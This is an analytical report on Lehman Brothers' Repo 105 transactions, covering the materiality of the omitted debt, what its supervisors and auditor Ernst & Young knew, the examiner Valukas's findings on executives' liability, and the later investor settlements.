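Legally, an omission misleads investors only if the missing fact is material. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". The fact does not have to be important enough to change the investor's decision.

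The best-known evidence is the materiality threshold in Ernst & Young's working papers for the 2007 audit. An item was usually material if, alone or combined with others, it moved net leverage by 0.1 or more, "typically $1.8 billion". Repo 105 moved the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9 at the three quarter-ends, at least 17 times the threshold, and the sums involved were 21 to 28 times the dollar figure. The multiples differ apparently because the dollar figure was out of date. It implies tangible equity capital of $18 billion, close to Lehman's level in mid-2006. By February 2008, a change of 0.1 in net leverage corresponded to about $2.6 billion.

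However, this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the auditors were describing when Lehman should reopen or adjust a closed balance sheet, in practice mainly to correct it. A threshold for corrections shows that people inside the firm cared about tenths of a point, but it does not establish what a reasonable investor would want to know about transactions the firm believed it had recorded correctly.

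Lehman's own conduct is better evidence that the effect mattered. On 25 February 2008, four days before the quarter ended, Clement Bernard asked traders to find another $5 billion of reductions, which would lower the net leverage ratio by about 0.2, so that the firm could meet its target of 15.2. Three weeks later Callan presented a fall of 0.7 to analysts as proof of discipline. Repo 105 had lowered the ratio by 1.9, so its effect was worth explaining too. Lehman's finance staff could not have overlooked the size of that effect. In December 2007, eight weeks before the firm filed its 10-K, Anuraj Bismal of the balance sheet group wrote that net leverage would be 18.0 without Repo 105, compared with about 16.3 with it.

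The rating agencies did not know about Repo 105. They told Valukas that Lehman's use of it was material or significant information that they would have wanted. Their answers call for some caution, since few analysts would deny an interest in $50 billion of missing debt after a bankruptcy. Wanting the information also doesn't mean they would have lowered Lehman's rating because of it. But Lehman had designed its leverage ratio with the agencies in mind.

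### How good is the defence?

The press quickly judged Lehman's accounting deceptive. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010), a blog post, concluded that Lehman was "cooking the books". It also reported that Valukas had found Fuld and two of his finance chiefs grossly negligent, but he had found only enough evidence for a court to consider the claim. In Marketplace's *Lehman execs manipulated data* (2010), Christopher Whalen of Institutional Risk Analytics said the effect of Lehman's techniques was to hide debt, and compared them with those of Enron and WorldCom, which had collapsed in accounting scandals.

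*Lehman Brothers whats all the fuss about*, by Financial Training Partners, takes a calmer view. It accepts that the amounts were material by the auditors' test, but recommends judging them as a credit analyst would, by comparing reported and adjusted net leverage. This comparison helps Lehman in one respect, because leverage fell in both quarters on either measure. In the second quarter, the adjusted fall, from 17.3 to 13.9, was slightly larger than the reported one. An investor who only wanted to know whether Lehman was reducing its leverage would not have been misled.

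The filings would have misled an investor who wanted to know how much Lehman had borrowed. Counting the Repo 105 assets adds less than two points to the net leverage ratio, but that is an increase of 11 to 15 per cent. At the end of May 2008, a 7.2 per cent fall in the value of net assets would have wiped out Lehman's tangible equity capital, rather than the 8.3 per cent implied by the reported ratio. The adjustment also affects comparisons with other banks, since Lehman's staff believed that none of its main rivals still used such trades.

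Even here, the distortion was limited. In June, Buckingham expected Lehman's new capital to bring net leverage down to 10, by far the lowest in the industry and apparently 25 to 35 per cent below its rivals. Counting Repo 105, the figure would have been about 11.5, still 14 to 25 per cent below them. Counting it would have hurt Lehman more in the spring, when, by Callan's own analysis, the reported ratio was already heading towards the high end of Lehman's peer group.

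Lehman's strongest argument is that the missing securities were liquid and mostly safe. A loss large enough to ruin the firm would have come from its mortgages and property, which all stayed on the balance sheet, so investors lost sight only of some harmless assets. But Lehman had chosen a ratio that gave every asset it counted the same weight. If it thought that government bonds should not count, it could have excluded them openly, as it did with secured lending, and let analysts decide whether they agreed. Instead it removed a varying amount for a few days without telling anyone. And although the bonds were safe to own, the debt against them was still short-term debt that Lehman had to renew.

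Even if SFAS 140 permitted Lehman to record the trades as sales, its filings could still have been misleading, so Valukas left the accounting question open. He relies on several precedents. In 2006 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive. The judges wrote that a company can follow particular accounting rules and still produce misleading statements, and that its statements as a whole must accurately reflect its finances. Another New York court had reasoned similarly in 2004, in a case about the telecoms company Global Crossing. In 2002 the SEC had told PNC, a US bank, that complying with accounting rules does not excuse incomplete disclosure, especially if the purpose of a transaction is to achieve a particular reported result.

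None of these cases was about repos, and a court could have distinguished them. But they fit the purpose of the MD&A. If accounting rules keep a debt off the balance sheet, readers depend on the managers' own account to learn that it exists. A firm that relies on such a rule has more to explain, and Lehman explained nothing. Valukas thought the executives and the auditor had raised credible points that might succeed as a defence, but he still concluded that a court should hear the claims.

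### Did Repo 105 bring Lehman down?

The evidence that Lehman's misleading filings caused its bankruptcy is weak. Valukas traces Lehman's balance-sheet trouble to a growth strategy that Fuld led in 2006 and early 2007. As the property market weakened, Lehman spent more of its own capital on acquisitions, commercial property and loans to finance buyouts. Its illiquid assets grew from $41 billion in 2006 to $115 billion in 2007 and $120 billion by early 2008. Repo 105 did not create or remove these assets, and Lehman used it most heavily when they were already on its books.

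Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, gives a similar account of Lehman's final months. Lehman suffered huge losses on securities backed by subprime mortgages and other risky debt, and its share price fell. Rating agencies downgraded many of its holdings, and lenders including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup demanded more collateral, which made it harder for Lehman to borrow. Ernst & Young denied any wrongdoing and blamed market conditions. Those conditions may plausibly explain the collapse, but they do not answer the complaint about the filings, since investors need accurate accounts most when markets are falling.

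Repo 105 could still have affected the collapse indirectly, by giving Lehman more time. Valukas argues that executives who kept it from the board prevented directors from making well-informed decisions about leverage. If the directors had seen a leverage ratio of 17.8 for November 2007 instead of 16.1, they might have insisted on new equity in January 2008, when Lehman's share price was still high. The higher ratio might instead have frightened lenders and brought the crisis forward, and neither possibility can be tested.

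The harm to investors is easier to identify, and it does not depend on what caused the bankruptcy. Lehman publicised its falling leverage in the weeks before it raised $6 billion of new capital in June 2008. The people who bought those shares did not know that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of May.

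## What did the supervisors know?

By then, officials from the SEC and the New York Fed had been monitoring Lehman on site for more than ten weeks. They had arrived just after the March weekend on which JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, and Lehman sent them figures every day. When Valukas questioned Lehman's executives about the firm's reporting, they repeatedly said that the government had received full information and had never seriously objected. That was wrong for Repo 105, which Lehman had not told the agencies about. It was closer to the truth for Lehman's reserve of cash and easily sold securities, which officials at both agencies came to regard as smaller than Lehman claimed.

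### Who had which powers

The SEC had legal authority over Lehman's American broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded securities, but not over the parent company. When Congress reorganised financial regulation in 1999, it gave no agency the power to supervise a large investment-banking group as a whole. A few years later the European Union began to require that financial groups operating there be supervised as a whole, under European rules or equivalent ones. The big American investment banks preferred to be supervised by the SEC, which created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme for them in 2004. Lehman joined in 2005.

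A firm that joined the SEC's program agreed to let the agency supervise the whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its required capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula. The firm could leave, but it would then have come under European regulation, so Valukas thinks it had little choice in practice.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes the terms of membership. Each firm had to document its risk controls, open its books to inspectors and report regularly on its finances. It had to hold capital equal to at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. It also needed enough liquidity to last a year without new unsecured borrowing. The programme set no limit on leverage.

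About 13 SEC staff monitored the firms, three to a firm, and another seven carried out inspections. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, Bear Stearns complied with the capital and liquidity rules until it collapsed. SEC staff had noticed its high leverage, its growing holdings of mortgage securities and its weak risk management, but had not made it change course. The Inspector General's auditors did not check Bear Stearns' own figures or claim that poor supervision caused its failure. Their work did not focus on Lehman, though the same SEC supervisors oversaw it under the same rules.

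SEC staff saw a draft of the audit in the summer of 2008, while Lehman was still in business, but did not treat Lehman differently as a result. When Valukas asked about this, Matthew Eichner, an assistant director in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme, said "We were tied to the mast here" and that there had been little room to redesign anything.

The New York Fed's position was different because it was a lender. In March 2008 it began offering investment banks loans against collateral, and it wanted to know whether a borrower could repay. A chronology compiled for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, records that the New York Fed's on-site monitoring focused on liquidity (FCIC 2010). Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, described it as a "rather late, reluctant creditor". He and his staff repeatedly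 told Valukas that the SEC was Lehman's primary regulator. The New York Fed could press Lehman to raise capital, and Geithner did so in several calls to Fuld, but its role was not to enforce rules.

Lehman also owned a savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the part of the Treasury that supervised such banks, examined the parent company to see how it might affect the savings bank. In July 2008 its examiners reported that Lehman had made an "outsized bet" on commercial property, in breach of its own risk limits, and that selling a substantial part of it might be key to the firm's survival. The warning was accurate, but Valukas found no clear sign that anyone ordered Lehman to act on it.

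None of these agencies approved Lehman's annual and quarterly reports. A company files its 10-K without needing the SEC's consent, is responsible for its contents, and may later receive questions from SEC staff. The fact that Lehman filed its reports is therefore no evidence that anyone at the SEC had checked them. The staff who ask those questions work in the Division of Corporation Finance, not in the division that supervised Lehman. The two divisions did not work together closely, and the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that they collaborate better. It also found that Corporation Finance had reviewed Bear Stearns' 10-K for 2006 so late that investors lost information they could have used. Corporation Finance rejected both recommendations that followed from this finding.

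### What they said about Repo 105

The examiner interviewed six SEC staff members who had helped to monitor Lehman, and Lehman had told none of them about Repo 105. Eichner, interviewed separately, had not known about it either, but he doubted that it would have alarmed his team. He said they gave little weight to leverage figures for complicated firms, and the volume of Repo 105 would not have signalled "that something was terribly wrong".

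Eichner's answer fits the way the programme worked. The SEC relied on a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, in which the safe bonds that Lehman used for Repo 105 count for little. Removing them for a week would hardly have changed the ratio. Eichner was speaking only about supervision and had no part in monitoring what Lehman told investors.

Officials at the New York Fed reacted more strongly. Geithner did not recall knowing about Repo 105 but said it "would have been a huge issue" at a bank the New York Fed supervised. Jan Voigts, an examining officer who monitored Lehman on site, was surprised to hear that a firm could remove assets through a repo using an English legal opinion and take them back the next quarter. Arthur Angulo, a senior vice president in bank supervision, thought Repo 105 went further than other kinds of balance-sheet management. Thomas Baxter, the general counsel,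 knew in general that firms tidied their balance sheets at month-end and quarter-end but did not connect the practice with Lehman.

These officials were speaking a year after the largest bankruptcy in US history, when it was easy to say that they would have objected. Voigts and Angulo gave more useful answers, because both named a detail that could have led them to the practice. Lehman was borrowing against very safe bonds at a bigger haircut than the market required, and both men said they would have wanted to know about "off-market" trades like that. A supervisor could have noticed such a trade without knowing anything about SFAS 140, but only from figures on individual trades, and the daily reports to the New York Fed gave totals. By 2008 a large haircut also had an innocent explanation, since nervous lenders were asking for more collateral anyway.

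The OTS came closest to finding Repo 105. One of its examination reports documented the group's repos and covered the borrowing and lending of Lehman's two main broker-dealers, including LBIE, the London company through which every Repo 105 passed. But the report does not mention repos recorded as sales, by name or description, and Ronald Marcus, who led the agency's continuous examination of Lehman from March 2008, had not heard of them. Lehman's controllers entered the sales by hand afterwards, so an examiner who studied repos as a source of funding would have seen only secured loans from well-known banks. The sales appeared in the accounts, which the OTS was not responsible for auditing.

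### What Lehman told them about its liquidity

Lehman's liquidity pool held cash, government securities and other assets that the firm could quickly turn into cash. Lehman told investors that the pool was meant to cover a year of expected payments even if the firm could issue no new unsecured debt. As a last resort, the pool could also replace some lost repo funding. Lehman reported a pool of $34 billion for the first quarter of 2008, $45 billion for the second and $42 billion for the third.

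Supervisors could follow Lehman's reported liquidity pool much more closely than investors could. From March 2008 the New York Fed's monitors received two written liquidity reports a day and a spoken estimate of the pool. Paolo Tonucci, Lehman's treasurer, also briefed Voigts in person. The monitors wrote a daily report for their colleagues on the pool, Lehman's funding, its share price and its banks' demands. Lehman also sent the SEC a daily summary. Between 18 August and 12 September the reported pool stayed between $38 billion and $42 billion, so Lehman was not raising it just for the end of the quarter, and the problem was what it counted in the pool.

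No law or accounting rule defined a liquid asset for this purpose. In February 2008 SEC staff wrote a memorandum telling their inspectors to check that the parent company could use the assets without restriction and turn them into cash, usually within 24 hours. Tonucci told Valukas that Lehman allowed five days, but Lehman's international treasurer did not know of this definition and Valukas found no document stating it. Eichner said he had passed the 24-hour standard on to Lehman, which did have a copy of the memorandum, but there is no evidence that the SEC told Lehman to comply. Bear Stearns' crisis came three weeks after the memorandum, and the SEC never fully carried out the planned inspections. Eichner said the samples its staff tested were not statistically significant, and nobody reported to him that Lehman had failed.

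The demands of Lehman's clearing banks, which settled its trades, mattered more than the difference between one day and five. JPMorgan cleared Lehman's triparty repos, in which a bank holds the collateral and moves the cash between borrower and lender. Each morning the overnight lenders got their cash back, Lehman got its securities back, and JPMorgan lent Lehman the money it needed until it had arranged the next night's loans. JPMorgan had been lending against the full value of the securities, but in March 2008 it began to phase in a haircut. It later asked for more collateral because it believed that the overnight lenders had underestimated the risk. Other banks also sought protection.

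| Date in 2008 | Bank | What Lehman provided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Citigroup | $2 billion in cash |
| 19 June | JPMorgan | Securities with a face value of about $5.7 billion, the first of several transfers |
| 25 August | Bank of America | $500 million, returnable on three days' notice |
| 28 August | HSBC | More than $800 million |
| 9–12 September | JPMorgan | More than $8 billion in cash |

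Lehman kept counting most of these assets in its liquidity pool. On paper it could withdraw the Citigroup deposit, but Tonucci admitted to the New York Fed in July that Citigroup would stop clearing Lehman's trades if Lehman withdrew most of the money. Lehman described the pool as mainly cash and government bonds, which was accurate at the end of May, but the securities it gave JPMorgan in June fit that description poorly because they included packages of corporate loans and commercial property debt.

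Lehman designed at least one of these pledges with its reporting in mind. Andrew Yeung, an in-house lawyer, recalled that Daniel Fleming, who managed the firm's cash and collateral, told him to limit JPMorgan's claim on the collateral in their August agreement to the working day. Lehman could then describe the assets as free of any claim when it reported its liquidity. This resembles Repo 105 on a daily cycle, since the bank held a claim during the day, when it was lending, and released it overnight. Even daily reporting would miss such a claim if the figures described the firm's position overnight.

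The argument for counting the collateral applied to only one kind of emergency. As Angulo pointed out to Voigts in August, if the overnight lenders refused to renew their loans, JPMorgan would no longer need the collateral and Lehman could borrow against it elsewhere. But Lehman could not have used it to repay a bond or meet a demand from a derivatives counterparty without losing the service that kept its repos going. Angulo wrote that it did not feel right to call these assets "unencumbered", Lehman's word for assets that nobody else had a claim on, and Voigts agreed.

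By the second week of September, the sums were too large to dismiss as a quibble over definitions. According to Courthouse News, a legal news service, Valukas said that Lehman reported $41 billion of liquidity on the weekend before it failed without disclosing that more than $15 billion of it was encumbered. Michael Hsu, an SEC analyst, put the encumbered amount higher. On 12 September, the Friday before the bankruptcy, he wrote to a colleague at the New York Fed that the pool was "almost totally locked up" with clearing banks, $15 billion of it at JPMorgan and $10 billion at others. By these two counts, Lehman could still freely use somewhere between $16 billion and $26 billion, and Hsu's wording suggests that he thought even $16 billion was too high. SEC staff later told Valukas they had believed at the time that $34 billion was unencumbered, which is hard to reconcile with Hsu's e-mail.

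### What they did with what they knew

The SEC learned about the Citigroup deposit in June. Its staff thought the money did not belong in Lehman's liquidity pool, told a more senior official, and left it out of their own calculations. The New York Fed worked out on 20 August that Lehman had about $7 billion less liquidity than it reported, and began to subtract the collateral that clearing banks held. Neither agency told Lehman to correct the figure it gave investors.

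Eichner's explanation was that the SEC applied a stricter standard than the firms did and was comfortable with published numbers that the firms had agreed with their accountants. Voigts thought that how Lehman reported its liquidity was a matter "between Lehman, the SEC, and the world". The SEC also told Valukas that it had little authority over the firms' liquidity practices, but Lehman had complied with it twice before. In 2005 the SEC objected to Lehman's counting a $1.5 billion bank credit line as liquidity, and in late 2007 or early 2008 it asked Lehman to stop counting some commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt.

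A better reason for silence is that an official correction in August might have started the run that everyone feared. But silence also left investors to rely on Lehman's own figures. On 10 September Lowitt told them that the pool stood at $42 billion and did not mention the collateral. The next day analysts at Buckingham Research cited that figure when they wrote that liquidity risk appeared low.

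Valukas found too little evidence to say that any of Lehman's managers had breached a duty in reporting the liquidity pool, partly because the SEC and the New York Fed had known something about the doubtful items and had not asked for a correction. His other reasons included that no standard existed and that the doubtful items became a large part of the total only in late August.

Supervisors also had the results of stress tests, which estimate how a firm would fare in a crisis. The New York Fed modeled one test on the run on Bear Stearns and designed a milder version called "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both, and would have needed another $84 billion to survive the first and $15 billion to survive the second. In June it failed another test with revised assumptions, again by $15 billion. Lehman ran its own test on similar assumptions and reported in early July that it would survive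 with $13.1 billion to spare, about $28 billion better than the New York Fed's last result. As far as Valukas could tell, no agency required Lehman to do anything in response. Lehman, meanwhile, showed its own results to rating agencies and trading partners.

Geithner believed that Lehman needed to fund itself more conservatively and had told Fuld to find capital or a stronger partner. By June, the supervisors had measured the danger fairly well without knowing about Repo 105, but some of the steps they could have ordered, such as selling assets at a discount, carried their own risks.

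### What the agencies told each other

The SEC and the New York Fed could draw on the same data and speak to the same people at Lehman, which sometimes briefed them together, but they often did not share their conclusions with each other. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Cox, the chairman of the SEC, personally helped negotiate an agreement to exchange information. Bernanke recalled that one "tricky" point was whether the SEC could open an investigation based on information from the Fed. The agencies signed the agreement on 7 July 2008, nearly four months after the monitors had arrived.

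Under the agreement, each agency would provide information about the investment banks "to the extent requested", so an official had to know that information existed before asking for it. The New York Fed asked for two SEC reviews that compared the investment banks' commercial property holdings and their liquidity, but the SEC declined. It later explained that both were still drafts when Lehman failed. The New York Fed's staff saw no duty to volunteer information to an agency that did not always share its own. When they concluded in August that $7 billion of Lehman's pool was tied up, they apparently took no steps to make sure the SEC knew. The SEC already had the Citigroup deposit in its calculations, but Tonucci had assured its staff that a $5 billion pledge to JPMorgan would not affect the pool.

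Officials also disagreed about the SEC's competence. Baxter thought the programme had too few people and that they lacked the necessary skills, and Bernanke considered the SEC out of its depth. Cox replied that other agencies, including the Treasury and the Fed, would not keep hiring his staff if they were so poor. According to Courthouse News, Valukas said that the Fed had lacked the authority, that the SEC had lacked the skills, and that better communication would have raised concerns earlier. He is probably right about the liquidity pool. The New York Fed understood in August what the SEC fully grasped only on 12 September, and the SEC was the agency with a record of making Lehman remove assets.

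Better communication would not have helped with Repo 105, since neither agency had anything to tell the other about it. Nor would it have helped the New York Fed follow the transfers of assets among Lehman's own companies. In an e-mail, Voigts compared these transfers to three-card monte, a street game in which the dealer moves the cards too fast for the player to follow. He told Valukas that the New York Fed never adequately understood them. Some Repo 105 trades relied on such transfers, although Voigts was writing about their effect on the liquidity pool.

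### Concealment, questions and data

Lehman kept Repo 105 from its supervisors by not mentioning it. Nobody at the agencies described asking about it and receiving a false answer. The clearest concealment concerned the liquidity pool, which officials did ask about. In late August Tonucci told the New York Fed, as he had told the SEC, that the clearing banks' demands would not affect the pool. That was true only of the reported figure, because Lehman still counted the assets involved. The SEC also did not know about two agreements, of 26 August and 9 September, that gave JPMorgan much more power over collateral in the pool.

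The SEC missed Repo 105 in large part because of the questions it asked. It was most worried about liquidity, and Repo 105 was short-term debt that Lehman had to keep refinancing. But the SEC's liquidity rule dealt with the loss of unsecured borrowing and assumed that a firm with good collateral could always borrow against it, perhaps on worse terms. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the SEC said that no regulatory model then in use had allowed for such lending stopping altogether. If secured lending was always available, Repo 105 was harmless, because Lehman could pledge the returned bonds again. Bear Stearns had shown in March that lenders could refuse even high-quality bonds. The New York Fed's stress tests took account of this, but its staff were testing whether Lehman could survive a run, which did not lead them to check how Lehman had arrived at its published leverage.

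Better data might have prompted supervisors to ask the right question. The member firms sent the SEC monthly reports as well as quarterly ones. A careful comparison of the monthly balance sheets should have shown net assets dipping at the ends of quarters, as Lehman had told investors in its 10-K for 2006. But the totals would not have shown why, because real sales of securities before a reporting date produce the same dip as Repo 105. Baxter's answer also suggests that officials regarded some tidying up as normal.

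From April 2008, Lehman sent its senior managers a daily balance-sheet scorecard that showed the amount of Repo 105 for each business. The monitors were already receiving other daily reports, and if they had asked for this one, they could have seen the total double during May.

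## What did the auditor, lawyers and directors do, and who was held liable?

All three of Lehman's finance chiefs in 2007 and 2008, Chris O'Meara, Erin Callan and Ian Lowitt, received that daily scorecard. Bart McDade, whom Lehman had put in charge of shrinking its balance sheet, had asked for it. When Valukas interviewed the finance chiefs in 2009, they remembered that Repo 105 existed and that it reduced the balance sheet, but not the amount Lehman had used.

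### What the executives knew

O'Meara was finance chief from December 2004 until Callan replaced him on 1 December 2007. According to an internal presentation of July 2006, he and Edward Grieb, then the controller, had capped Repo 105 at $17 billion, or "1 x leverage", and Repo 108 at a further $5 billion. Lehman's tangible equity capital was about $17 billion at the time. Removing that amount from net assets lowers the net leverage ratio by exactly one, so Lehman seems to have based the cap on how far the trades could move its published ratio. Under the same presentation, staff were to keep the amount outstanding during a month at about 80 per cent of the month-end figure. Lehman broke both rules. The February 2008 total lowered the ratio by 1.9, and Lehman began May with about half the Repo 105 it had at the end of that month.

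O'Meara told Valukas he had "no specific recollection" of helping to set the limits. Grieb remembered many conversations with him about Repo 105 and said the two of them had set the limits with Gerard Reilly, another finance executive. O'Meara kept some influence after he became chief risk officer. Ten days before the quarter closed in May 2008, when several banks were cutting back, a colleague suggested asking him for a temporary increase in Repo 105.

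Martin Kelly, who succeeded Grieb as controller, told Valukas that he had raised five concerns with Callan. He thought Lehman's reputation could suffer if investors learned that it used these trades only to shrink its balance sheet. He also worried about the programme's size, its technical accounting basis, the jump at each quarter-end and his understanding that no rival was doing the same. According to Kelly, Callan understood the concerns, accepted that there was a risk and let the practice continue. Her reaction gave him some comfort, because he inferred that senior managers already knew about the programme.

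Callan remembered talking to Kelly in late February or March 2008. She said he was to find out whether Lehman was the only firm using the trades and to consult Ernst & Young. She could not recall whether he had reported back, and suggested that the near-collapse of Bear Stearns had pushed the matter aside. She believed the total at the end of February had been "twenty something" billion dollars. That is close to the $23 billion on the scorecard for 7 April, when Lehman was between quarter-ends, so she may have been remembering a real number. But on 28 March she had attended an executive committee meeting whose papers gave the quarter-end figure of $49.1 billion, and twelve days later she signed the quarterly report.

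Kelly said that he raised the same points with Lowitt, more briefly because Lowitt already knew the programme well, and got the same result. Lowitt remembered no such conversation. On 28 February 2008 Lowitt had asked John Feraca, who ran the repo desk, why the amount changed from quarter to quarter. Lowitt told Valukas that he had been trying to judge how "material" it was. In June Reilly sent Lowitt a document that gave the latest quarter-end total as $50.3 billion. Lowitt signed the next quarterly report on 10 July.

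Fuld, the chief executive, said he did not remember Repo 105 and would have been concerned to learn that Lehman was temporarily removing assets in this way. His papers for the 28 March meeting, which he apparently missed, included the $49.1 billion figure. His lawyer told Valukas that Fuld did not use a computer and could not open attachments on his BlackBerry. McDade, however, said that in June he had taken Fuld through the totals for the last three quarter-ends and told him that Lehman should halve its use of the trades. He also said that Fuld "knew about the accounting". McDade's account had changed since his first interview, when he denied knowing that the total ever exceeded $20 billion.

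McDade became president on 12 June 2008 and capped Repo 105 at $25 billion for the third quarter. Staff expected it to fall to zero in the fourth. Andrew Morton, the head of the Fixed Income Division, replied that the business trading government bonds and similar securities "cannot survive at these levels". Lehman's senior managers were discussing how to operate without Repo 105 in the same weeks that they prepared a quarterly report that omitted it.

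Valukas left it to a court to decide whose memory to trust, and wrote that it would have to weigh each denial against the "notable, collective lack of memory" of a $50 billion programme among Lehman's top executives. The written record may also leave out some of the discussions. In December 2007 Marie Stewart, the head of accounting policy, told a colleague that Repo 105 had become a conversation for the finance chief, and that further discussion was "best by conversations and not email".

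### The board and the disclosure lawyers

Valukas reports that none of Lehman's former directors had known about Repo 105. Between September 2007 and July 2008, managers repeatedly briefed the board and its committees on leverage, but Valukas found no presentation that mentioned the trades. On 7 May 2008, managers told the finance and risk committee that Lehman's balance-sheet targets should bring net leverage down to 12 by the end of the quarter. The committee could not have known how much Repo 105 would lower that figure.

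Directors disagreed about whether they had missed anything important. Sir Christopher Gent thought the volume of Repo 105 transactions required disclosure to the audit committee and further investigation. Roger Berlind would have asked the auditors to test the transactions. But Henry Kaufman did not consider $50 billion significant, even if it moved net leverage by about two points. He would have wanted to hear about Repo 105 only if it was "huge" and broke the law or specific accounting rules. His answer weakens the argument that an informed board would have stopped the practice, since at least one director might have accepted the same assurances that satisfied Lowitt.

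According to Valukas, Lehman's outside disclosure counsel, the lawyers who advised it on its filings, did not know about the trades either. The filings' general statement that repos were loans gave them little reason to ask.

### What Ernst & Young checked

Ernst & Young was better placed to see the problem, because it knew Lehman's policy and also audited the parent company's accounts. William Schlich, the lead partner on the audit, told Valukas that his firm had known about Repo 105 for many years. He said it had not helped to write the policy and had not "approved" it, but had become "comfortable" with it and agreed with Lehman's reading of SFAS 140, the accounting standard Lehman relied on to record the trades as sales. The firm's "theoretical" review examined whether Lehman understood the rule, but did not check whether the actual trades complied with it.

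In August and November 2007, Lehman gave its auditors its "netting grid", a list of all the methods it used to reduce its balance sheet. The grid listed Repo 105 totals of $24.5 billion for November 2006 and $29.3 billion for February 2007. The November 2007 version had no figures after February, although Lehman was about to close its year with $38.6 billion outstanding. Schlich did not know whether anyone at Ernst & Young had asked for newer numbers. He said that the audit did not require the firm to consider the volume or timing of the trades, so it had not looked for a trend.

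Kelly had told the auditors that Lehman could not get a true sale opinion under US law, but Ernst & Young had not reviewed the Linklaters letter that Lehman relied on instead. Schlich did not know whether anyone at the American firm had ever read it, and pointed out that Ernst & Young in the UK audited LBIE, Lehman's London company. Lowitt told Valukas that he had never worried about Repo 105 because he believed Ernst & Young had approved it years before, which was more than the auditors said they had done.

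Ernst & Young's defence was that Lehman had applied the accounting rules correctly. In Schlich's view, the volume of a transaction has no bearing on that question, and the removal of the bonds from the balance sheet was a result of the rules, not the motive for the trades. He was right about volume in that the same accounting treatment applies to a $1 billion sale and a $50 billion one. But he also accepted that the auditor had to make sure Lehman's disclosures were not materially misstated, and volume does matter to that. He would not say whether the volumes were material or whether an accurate application of SFAS 140 could still produce misleading accounts. When pressed, he conceded that "when you look at a balance sheet issue, volume is a factor".

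His claim about motive is harder to accept. In 2005 the SEC's staff warned companies against transactions structured to produce accounting results that did not match their economics. Ernst & Young did not consider whether Repo 105 was such a transaction, although Lehman's own staff could hardly name a purpose for it other than its accounting result.

### Matthew Lee's warning

On 16 May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet accounting, wrote to senior managers about possible breaches of the firm's code of ethics. He made six allegations, including that Lehman had tens of billions of dollars of balances it could not substantiate and did not value its illiquid assets realistically. None of the six concerned Repo 105. Thomas Cruikshank, who chaired the board's audit committee, wanted a full investigation of everything Lee raised, in the letter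 or afterwards, and Lehman's internal auditors worked on it with Ernst & Young. On 5 June Schlich told colleagues that the letter was "pretty ugly" on its face, but that he was confident it would not cause significant problems for Lehman's financial reporting.

Schlich and his colleague Hillary Hansen interviewed Lee a week later. According to Hansen's notes, Lee said Lehman had used Repo 105 and Repo 108 to move $50 billion off its balance sheet, and that the assets had come back five days later. She recalled that he had "rattled off" this and other concerns that were not in his letter. Schlich remembered nothing about Repo 105 from the interview but did not dispute her notes.

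The two auditors then asked Reilly, who told them, by Schlich's account, that he knew nothing of a $50 billion total. Hansen came away believing the figure was wrong. Reilly's e-mails contradict what he told them. On 28 March he had sent Callan and others the document showing a February total of $49.1 billion, and on 17 June he circulated the one showing $50.3 billion for May. He died before Valukas reported, so nobody could ask him about the discrepancy. Ernst & Young did not pursue the matter, although Lehman's scorecards for the last days of May would have shown whether Lee was right.

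The day after the interview, Ernst & Young spoke to the audit committee but did not mention what Lee had said about Repo 105. It left the allegation out again on 8 July, when it went through the quarterly accounts with the committee. Two days later it signed its review of those accounts, stating that it knew of no material changes they needed. On 22 July Beth Rudofker, Lehman's head of internal audit, told the committee that the investigation of Lee's complaints had found no material issues. Ernst & Young, which attended that meeting, had not told Rudofker about Repo 105 either.

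In the auditors' favour, Lee had mentioned Repo 105 in passing, they had known about the policy for years, and a quarterly review is narrower than an annual audit. But the committee had asked to hear every allegation, so the auditors did not have to decide whether Lee was right before passing on what he said. Their failure to tell the committee is harder to explain as a difference of opinion about accounting than any other failure to pass on information about Repo 105.

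### The examiner's claims

Valukas found colorable claims, meaning claims with enough evidence for a court to hear, against four officers. He thought a court could find that Fuld and O'Meara were at least grossly negligent, meaning much more than careless, in causing Lehman to file misleading reports. He also found colorable claims that Callan and Lowitt had breached their fiduciary duties. The claims against O'Meara and Callan included their failure to tell the board about Repo 105. He found a colorable claim of malpractice against Ernst & Young. IOL's *UK audit watchdog closes Lehman probe* reports that he criticised the firm for failing to question and challenge improper or inadequate disclosures.

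He found no such claim against the directors. They had asked to hear everything Lee alleged, but the managers and auditors they relied on had not told them about the trades. The officers' failure to tell the board protected the directors and was also part of the case against the officers.

### Who paid

Valukas could identify claims but could not impose penalties. The money came from settlements:

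| Who paid | Who received it | Sum | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former directors and officers, and the banks that underwrote Lehman's securities | Investors in a class action | $516 million | First distribution August 2013 |
| UBS Financial Services | Buyers of structured products that Lehman had issued | $120 million | Court approval December 2013 |
| Ernst & Young | Investors in the class action | $99 million | Court approval after a hearing in April 2014 |
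| Ernst & Young | New York State, mostly for investors | $10 million | April 2015 |

The first and third sums come from *Lehman Brothers Holdings*, a summary by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G, and the UBS payment comes from BLB&G's *In re Lehman Brothers Equity/Debt Securities Litigation*. Not all of this money was for Repo 105, because the class action concerned the documents Lehman used to sell shares and bonds. Investors sued the directors as well as the officers, the underwriters and the auditor, as The D&O Diary's *E&Y Settles Lehman Brothers Securities Suit for $99 Million* (2013) explains. They could sue the directors despite the examiner's view of the directors' duties to Lehman, because the suit was about what Lehman had told investors.

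Ernst & Young settled after more than 50 depositions and a review of 26 million pages of documents, according to Financial Planning's *Ernst & Young Settles Lehman Investor Lawsuit for $99 Million*. The firm continued to deny all liability.

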